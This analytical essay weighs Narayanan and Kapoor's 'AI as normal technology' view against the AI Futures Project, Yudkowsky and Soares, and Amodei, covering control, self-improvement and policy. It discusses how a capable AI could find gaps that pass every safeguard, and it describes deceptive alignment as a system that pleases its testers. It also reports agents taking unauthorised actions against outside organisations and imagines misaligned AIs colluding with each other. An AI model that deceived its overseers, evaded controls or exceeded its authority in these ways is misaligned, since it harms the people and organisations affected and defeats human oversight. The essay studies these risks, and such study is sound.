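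Narayanan and Kapoor's guide said in September 2025 that the AI community was "nowhere close" to recursive self-improvement, a claim that has held up poorly. Fourteen months later, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed little catastrophic risk from automated R&D, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away.

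A second METR publication gives Narayanan and Kapoor more support. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested how well public models do work that matters for AI research. METR grades each task by how long human testers took to finish it. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR originally found that the length of task leading models could complete was doubling every four months. The update adds much longer tasks and shows some capabilities still growing exponentially. Models did worse where success depends on judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor said he was not surprised.

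These results match what Narayanan said in Seoul about tasks that computers cannot check. But poor judgement is a weakness of the AI itself, not an outside bottleneck, so better models could remove it. Narayanan seems to accept this. In a September 2026 Substack note, he wrote that AI might soon overcome its limits in creativity and judgement, and he set those limits aside in his argument.

Narayanan wrote that AI can take over anything people understand well enough to specify, but that people will still do the work of connecting tasks, which is hard to formalise. He called this human bottleneck "a good thing" and essential for staying in control, because it gives people regular points at which to oversee the process. "Full" self-improvement, in which AI builds its successors without people, could upset this division of work. Narayanan still denies that self-improvement would produce superintelligence,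 but he now treats it as a threat to control in its own right.

### Control without alignment

In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor write that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard" and needs no scientific breakthrough. They see only a limited role for the two most familiar methods, trusting the AI with safety decisions and having a person approve everything it does. If people must approve every action, they tend to approve without looking, or they lose business to competitors who skip the checks. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer methods that engineers and computer security specialists already use.

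At the bank in the earlier example, least privilege might let the AI pay existing suppliers but not add new ones. A circuit breaker would stop all payments once the day's total passed a threshold, and a fail-safe would keep money in the accounts if the software broke down. Staff could reverse any payment within a day. Auditors would test the AI before the bank used it and periodically afterwards, while a simpler and more reliable AI watched for unusual transactions. All these limits work the same way whatever the AI is trying to do.

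Safeguards also work better together. If three safeguards each stop 90% of harmful payments and fail independently, only one harmful payment in 1,000 gets through (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But an AI that understood all three could search for a payment that passes them all, so the failures would no longer be independent. The case for control therefore depends on how well the AI can find gaps that its overseers have missed. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to be much easier to control if it is not meaningfully more capable than people assisted by AI, and especially if it is not superhumanly persuasive.

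### Literal-minded and deceptive systems

Critics of this approach often mention the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that is told to make paperclips and takes over the world's resources to make more. Narayanan and Kapoor answer with the example of a robot whose owner asks it to fetch paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible. A robot that took the order too literally might ignore traffic laws or steal, and its makers would shut it down and redesign it. They argue that organisations give a system important decisions only after it has proved reliable in less important ones, so an over-literal system would fail long before it could do great harm.

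This works against systems that misbehave openly. A system that understood what its testers wanted, and had reasons to please them for the time being, would pass their tests. Researchers call this deceptive alignment, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception. They call it "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. They argue that developers already test for it, that advances in AI also help to detect it, and that defenders can examine the inside of a system while the system cannot do the same to them. They add that this last advantage depends on the system's design and on how much people invest in interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally. The essay does not show that interpretability will keep up with capability.

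The argument from early tests also assumes that companies test carefully and face consequences when their systems fail. The AI Futures Project's reply gives a counterexample, though it appears in an argument that AI spreads quickly, not in the discussion of control. In July 2025 the social media site X released what the group calls an untested update to its chatbot, Grok, which named itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. X took Grok down briefly, then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it for facts. The group concludes that the most aggressive actors set the speed of adoption, and that Narayanan and Kapoor look only at the most cautious ones.

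Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a chatbot's posts are not a high-stakes use. In the essay, they say the same of two earlier failures that developers should have caught, Microsoft's Bing chatbot and Google's Gemini image generator. X also noticed the problem and intervened within hours. The reply is harder to sustain for the defense contracts that followed. The AI Futures Project notes that in the same summer the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies, including xAI, the maker of Grok. The essay explicitly excludes military AI from its analysis, so its claims about control do not cover one of the three adopters that most worry the other side.

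### Defending against a capable adversary

The AI Futures Project considers control most useful in the early stages, while AI is close to human level. In its own scenario, a mediocre control system gives humanity enough time to survive. It expects control to fail later, and explains why with a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens. He says a good password is probably enough against any adversary except Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, which will replace your phone with phone-shaped uranium if it wants your data.

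The group argues that ordinary computer security works because defenders can assume that some parts of their system, such as a spam filter, are not working against them, that attackers have fewer resources than a state, and that no hacker will overturn the legal system that protects them. A hostile superintelligence would violate all of these assumptions. Intelligence services face something closer to this problem, and they put great effort into checking that their own officers are loyal, which the group compares to alignment. The group's own strategy is to keep a superintelligence from becoming hostile in the first place, which it likens to not having Mossad want to kill us.

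The Mossad analogy makes a good point about loyalty, but it assumes an agent that is already powerful. Mossad is dangerous because it already has money, staff, weapons and a state behind it. Narayanan and Kapoor want to stop AI from acquiring such things, and the analogy does not show that they would fail. Intelligence services also apply the principle of least privilege by limiting each officer to the secrets the job requires. Their practice supports using both loyalty and restricted access, and the AI Futures Project would agree for as long as control still works.

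In Seoul, Narayanan argued that a world where AI systems own companies and hire and fire workers would already be a catastrophe for human dignity and democratic government, whether or not the AI was aligned. People who treat such a world as inevitable and rely on alignment to make it safe seemed to him to be "against safety, not for safety". He admitted that keeping AI out of such roles would take policy, politics and "a lot of hard work". Even if the methods of control are easy, as the guide suggests, someone still has to make companies and governments use them.

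Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) and *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describe unauthorised actions by AI agents against real outside organisations. These incidents support the fear that AI agents will exceed their instructions, but also Narayanan and Kapoor's view that tighter limits on access can prevent much of the harm. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is the kind of outside check that Narayanan and Kapoor favour. However, the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's own report and the company could have vetoed publication, which gives Narayanan and Kapoor's opponents reason to doubt how much such checks would catch.

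## Whether the view demands drastic policy, and who holds it

People who expect humans to lose control of superintelligent AI want governments to act before that happens. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this leaves policymakers with a dilemma, because policies that reduce the risk from an uncontrollable superintelligence can increase the risks from normal AI, and vice versa.

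Open-weight models are the clearest example. If a government bans them, only a few companies will have the most capable AI, and the government can monitor those companies, which would help contain a superintelligence. But if AI is normal technology, the main dangers come from people who use it for their own ends, and the ban gives a few companies more power over everyone else. If the government encourages open models instead, it spreads that power, but nobody can take back a dangerous model once people have downloaded it.

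Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that compromise will work for measures like these. But most of their resilience policies avoid the problem. They think protecting the free press, funding research on AI risks, hiring technical experts into government and building early warning systems would help whatever AI turns out to be. The dilemma applies to fewer of them, including promoting open models, making AI widely available for defence and dividing regulation among several agencies. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend pursuing these "cautiously" and being ready to change course.

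### Limiting access or preparing for harm

Narayanan and Kapoor think nonproliferation would fail even at its own aim of keeping powerful AI in a few hands. Many organisations already publish their code, data and training methods, and the cost of training a given model keeps falling. A government pursuing the policy would therefore need harsher and harsher surveillance. Success would also be dangerous, because a flaw in one model would expose every product that relied on it, much as worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. If someone stole the model, a society that had relied on keeping it secret would have few other defences.

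Narayanan explained the alternative to Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, in a conversation published as *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025). If weak models spread first, people can build up an "immune system" and strengthen it as the models improve, but they will have had no practice if the first model to spread is very strong.

The AI Futures Project finds it surprising that spreading AI beyond anyone's control would help a government respond better to shocks. It asks whether tightening sanctions on terrorist groups would be easier with a few large banks or with thousands of cryptocurrencies. A rule is clearly easier to impose on a few banks, but Narayanan and Kapoor are more concerned with what happens when the rule fails, which the example does not address.

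The group's more serious objection is that resilience relies on defenders having good AI, which helps only if that AI works for them. In the worst branch of "AI 2027", the United States and China use misaligned AIs to defend against each other, and the two AIs make a deal with each other. Cotra raised the same possibility with Narayanan, who agreed that he was assuming defence would keep its advantage and that warning signs would appear if it did not.

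### Beliefs that people can reject

Narayanan and Kapoor could avoid the dilemma if they knew how likely each future was, but they think nobody does, for the same reasons they give against assigning probabilities to AI catastrophe. They add that forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude, and that it is uncertain whether a policy would raise or lower the risk, and by how much. Nonproliferation, for example, might make a catastrophe more likely.

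Narayanan and Kapoor also appeal to a principle of liberal democracy, under which a government may not restrict what people do on grounds that those people could reasonably dispute. On this principle, requiring a licence to develop a model needs a stronger justification than paying for research on defences. They say some opponents of California's AI safety bill were companies protecting their interests, but others were scholars who thought the government was exceeding its authority by acting on premises they did not share.

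The AI Futures Project challenges Narayanan and Kapoor to apply these standards to the risks they do want governments to address. Nobody has a precise model of how AI might erode social trust, and beliefs about bias and discrimination are also controversial. This is a good objection to the demand for well-founded probabilities, because Narayanan and Kapoor do not demand them for their own concerns. It is a weaker objection to the principle of liberty, because a government can respond to many social harms without restricting anyone. But Narayanan and Kapoor also support binding safety rules for companies, which some people reject. In practice they must be weighing how much a rule restricts people against how good the reasons for it are, and a strong enough case about superintelligence could justify restrictions on the same basis.

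### Asteroids, wars and a 2% risk

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, like the asteroid YR4, and contrast it with nuclear war. Whether the asteroid would hit the Earth was already determined, so the 2% chance astronomers gave it reflected only their incomplete knowledge. An estimated 10% chance of nuclear war in the next decade mostly reflects uncertainty about events that have not happened yet, so further observation is much less likely to resolve it.

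The AI Futures Project calls the distinction between uncertainty about nuclear war and uncertainty about AI incoherent. It argues that someone with complete knowledge of the future would put both risks at either 0% or 100%. Everyone else faces the same mixture of uncertainties in both cases, since a single unknown fact could decide the outcome, such as whether China's leader plans to invade Taiwan or whether future AI systems will behave like agents. Forecasters also disagree about the probability of nuclear war. On Metaculus, a quarter of them put the chance of one before 2050 at 16% or less, and a quarter put it at 40% or more. In another exchange, two groups of skilled forecasters gave estimates of the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war that differed tenfold.

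The point about complete knowledge proves too much, because it would also erase the difference between a tossed coin that is hidden and one that nobody has tossed. The point about decisive facts is better. It shows a difference of degree, and the group itself describes the distinction that way a few lines after calling it incoherent.

The two examples also show that a speculative risk can have a well-founded probability. Astronomers calculated the 2% from measurements of the asteroid's path, while forecasters of nuclear war rely mostly on judgement. So even if AI catastrophe is speculative in the way YR4 was, Narayanan and Kapoor still need their separate argument to show that estimates of its probability are unreliable.

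Even when research can settle whether a risk is real, someone must decide what to do in the meantime. Suppose an asteroid has a 2% chance of hitting Earth. An impact would do 1,000 units of damage, and a spacecraft that would certainly deflect it costs 10. For 1 unit, engineers could prepare a design that lets them build the spacecraft in time, no matter when they learn whether the asteroid will hit. The table gives the expected cost of each policy, first if the answer is sure to come early enough to act without preparation, and then if there is a 30% chance that it comes too late to do so.

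| Policy | Answer comes in time | 30% chance it comes too late |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 20 | 20 |
| Build the spacecraft now | 10 | 10 |
| Wait, and build only if the asteroid is on course | 0.2 | 6.14 |
| Prepare the design, then wait | 1.2 | 1.2 |

If the answer is sure to come in time, waiting is best, because there is a 98% chance that nobody will need the spacecraft. If it may come too late, the expected loss from waiting is 0.02 × (0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 1,000) = 6.14, and the cheap preparation is far better. The preparation remains the best choice at any probability of impact between about 0.34% and 90%, so people who disagree widely about the probability can still agree to prepare.

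This supports much of what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, since research and early warning systems impose little burden. It also supports their reluctance to start with the most burdensome measures. It does not support ignoring the risk, which the AI Futures Project reads them as favoring, although the group admits that they never recommend it.

The analogy fails on timing, because astronomers knew that YR4 could hit in 2032 and so knew how long they could wait, whereas nobody knows the last date on which people could still prevent a loss of control. The AI Futures Project makes a similar point with COVID-19. On 3 March 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described a dispute between "growthers", who extrapolated from the virus's spread in Wuhan, and "base-raters", who thought very bad outcomes unlikely because the world seldom changes so fast. The base-raters' caution is sensible most of the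 time, but because the virus was already spreading, the evidence they wanted was likely to come too late to be useful. The group concedes that other scares, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910, proved unfounded.

### The complaint about open models

The AI Futures Project calls the dilemma over open models a strawman. It does not want to ban open-source AI while leaving corporate AI alone, and it thinks few if any safety groups do. It says most attempts at regulation have included exceptions to protect open-source projects. It expects corporate AI to become dangerous long before open-source AI does, so it wants rules for large companies and treaties between countries. Such rules would reduce both the concentration of power and the risk of misalignment, and might even help open-source developers compete.

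Narayanan and Kapoor listed bans on open-weight models, licences and export controls as examples of nonproliferation, and they never wrote that their opponents would leave companies unrestricted. But their warning about concentrated power depends on the assumption that restrictions will protect the leading companies from competition. A rule that limits those companies first may instead expose them to more competition.

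The dilemma returns when an open model reaches the level at which the rule applies, because a company cannot withdraw a dangerous model that anyone can download. In her conversation with Narayanan, Cotra imagined discovering in 2027 that models were dangerous and wishing that governments had restricted open ones in 2025. She also valued open models for safety research, and called the question "very confusing". So at least one prominent writer on AI risk saw the dilemma much as Narayanan and Kapoor describe it, but had not chosen the side they assign to the superintelligence worldview.

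The two sides also disagree about where researchers put their effort. Narayanan and Kapoor write that AI safety researchers mostly study the dangerous things models can do and neglect questions that matter more if AI is normal technology, and they ask for more funding for those questions. The AI Futures Project says this description of the research is false. By its count, papers at major AI conferences on concerns such as bias and fairness outnumber papers on catastrophic misalignment by at least ten to one. Microsoft reported more than 400 people working on responsible AI in 2024, while the AI Futures Project estimates that all companies together employ about 125 researchers on alignment and extinction risk. It bases that estimate on a 2022 projection of 500 such researchers worldwide, assuming that a quarter work in companies.

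The estimate is rough, but the gap is wide enough that a better estimate would probably not reverse it. Whether the gap refutes Narayanan and Kapoor depends on what counts as safety research. Their main example of a neglected question is how criminals and other attackers actually use AI, and a large literature on fairness does not answer that question.

### Three sets of proposals

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute call for an international treaty to stop anyone from building superintelligence. Countries would jointly monitor large concentrations of AI chips and be prepared to use force against a data centre that broke the rules. This policy is drastic, and it asks humanity to unite against a common danger, as Narayanan and Kapoor say the worldview requires. It goes further than nonproliferation,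 which limits how many actors have a technology, because Yudkowsky and Soares want nobody to have superintelligence. Their treaty would concentrate power over computing hardware without giving any company or government a superintelligence.

The AI Futures Project has moved towards that position, or at least states it more openly. In its reply to the essay, it called Narayanan and Kapoor "maybe 75% allies" and praised their proposals on transparency, whistleblowers and incident reporting. In December 2026, Lifland wrote in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate an international slowdown. The group thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, the group would have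 America resume development as slowly as it could without losing. The charge of drastic policy applies to this plan too, although the pause would first affect the companies that already dominate the field.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, fits the description least well, even though he accepts much of the forecast behind it. In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had begun to speed up its own development. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. Yet in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he calls stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable". He proposes laws that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside companies, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement,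 and a slower pace at the frontier. According to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026), the speed limit would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself and delayed its next large training run by at least six weeks.

Narayanan and Kapoor also favour audits and outside evaluators. Amodei shares their emphasis on human choice, rejecting the idea that AI development is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. But he wants to slow development, while they would concentrate on deployment, and he defends export controls against China, which they count as nonproliferation. He also runs a company that the rules would affect. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job but hardly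 argues for it.

The policy half of the description therefore fits Yudkowsky and Soares best, the AI Futures Project fairly well, and Amodei only in part. All of them expect or fear AI far beyond human ability, so expecting such AI does not by itself commit anyone to drastic measures.

### What both sides signed

In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote "AI 2027". The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini brought them together and wrote the first draft. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* traces the project to a workshop that July, where some of them spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near term and were surprised to find none.

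Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, and that if someone develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade, things will not be normal at all. They define strong AGI as AI that can learn, adapt, work autonomously and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and do virtually everything people can do, faster and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view would have failed or stopped being useful if this happened within the decade. They don't expect it to, because they think strong AGI would need a long process of learning from real-world use and could not come straight out of a lab. At the time, Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035.

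This concession sets out a clear condition under which the normal technology view would be wrong. It also narrows the disagreement over policy. All five authors want developers to be open about their safety measures, and they want independent audits, stronger protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They would treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and keep current systems from autonomously controlling nuclear weapons, data centres, technology companies or government decisions. They also agree that rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous and that governments should watch for it. Narayanan and Kapoor had already described most of these policies as useful in any future. The shared list does not include a ban on open models or a pause in AI development.

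One of their shared forecasts now looks partly wrong. All five expected that in early 2029 the world would probably still look much as it did in 2025, with people doing most jobs and AI unable to "independently discover new science". *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams 2026) lists results from 2026, including thousands of newly found software vulnerabilities and a computer-checked proof, produced by AI, for one of mathematics' Millennium Prize problems. People chose the problem, but AI found a proof that mathematicians had not. If mathematics counts as science, the forecast failed more than two years early. It may still hold for sciences that depend on slow experiments, and the part about jobs can't be judged until 2029. Because both camps made the forecast, its failure doesn't directly favour either one, but it does show that both underestimated AI's capability in a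 forecast they considered cautious.

### Two worldviews or one scale

Many readers have looked for a position between the two camps. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say this is surprisingly hard because each worldview has its own account of how technology changes society. They conclude that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong. They also suggest that their view may already be the middle ground, since they expect larger effects on work than most economists who study the subject do.

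The philosopher Dan Williams sees the dispute as a matter of degree. He defines the "superintelligence perspective" as the predictions that recursive self-improvement, superintelligence and a transformation of the world will all come soon. Each prediction involves a direction, a speed and a scale. Williams is broadly sympathetic to the sceptics, among whom he counts Narayanan, but he thinks their strongest arguments show only that change will be slower, more uneven or smaller than believers expect. His definition also doesn't include policy or any comparison with a separate species, so people can hold the view he describes without accepting most of what Narayanan and Kapoor attach to it.

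Williams's evidence for the direction is stronger on capability than on society. In 2022, a group of superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI won gold in July 2025. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario of the years to 2026 has also held up well. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor call its technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say that its predictions about social effects mostly pointed the wrong way, which Kokotajlo conceded. Someone could therefore predict the direction of AI correctly and still be wrong about the direction of its social effects, which are what the normal technology view is about.

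The conversation between Cotra and Narayanan supports Williams more than the guide does. Both spoke of worldviews, but Cotra thought they differed most on how quickly, and with how little warning, the risks would appear. She described a spectrum with a company inventing a single brilliant algorithm in a basement at one end, and a company having to gather billions of examples for each job at the other. She hoped the truth lay near the second end, where small harms would appear before large ones, but thought it might lie nearer the first.

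Narayanan said he would reconsider if skills learned in games transferred well to open-ended tasks, or if a reliable general assistant appeared within a year or two. His views would also change substantially if records from inside AI companies showed AI rapidly gaining authority over teams and spending. Cotra also asked about a hypothetical trial in which AI enabled random high school students to make smallpox. Narayanan would still rather screen the materials they needed than stop AI development. But if the evidence were compelling and open models were too weak for attackers to use instead, he could see "some version of a pause being warranted".
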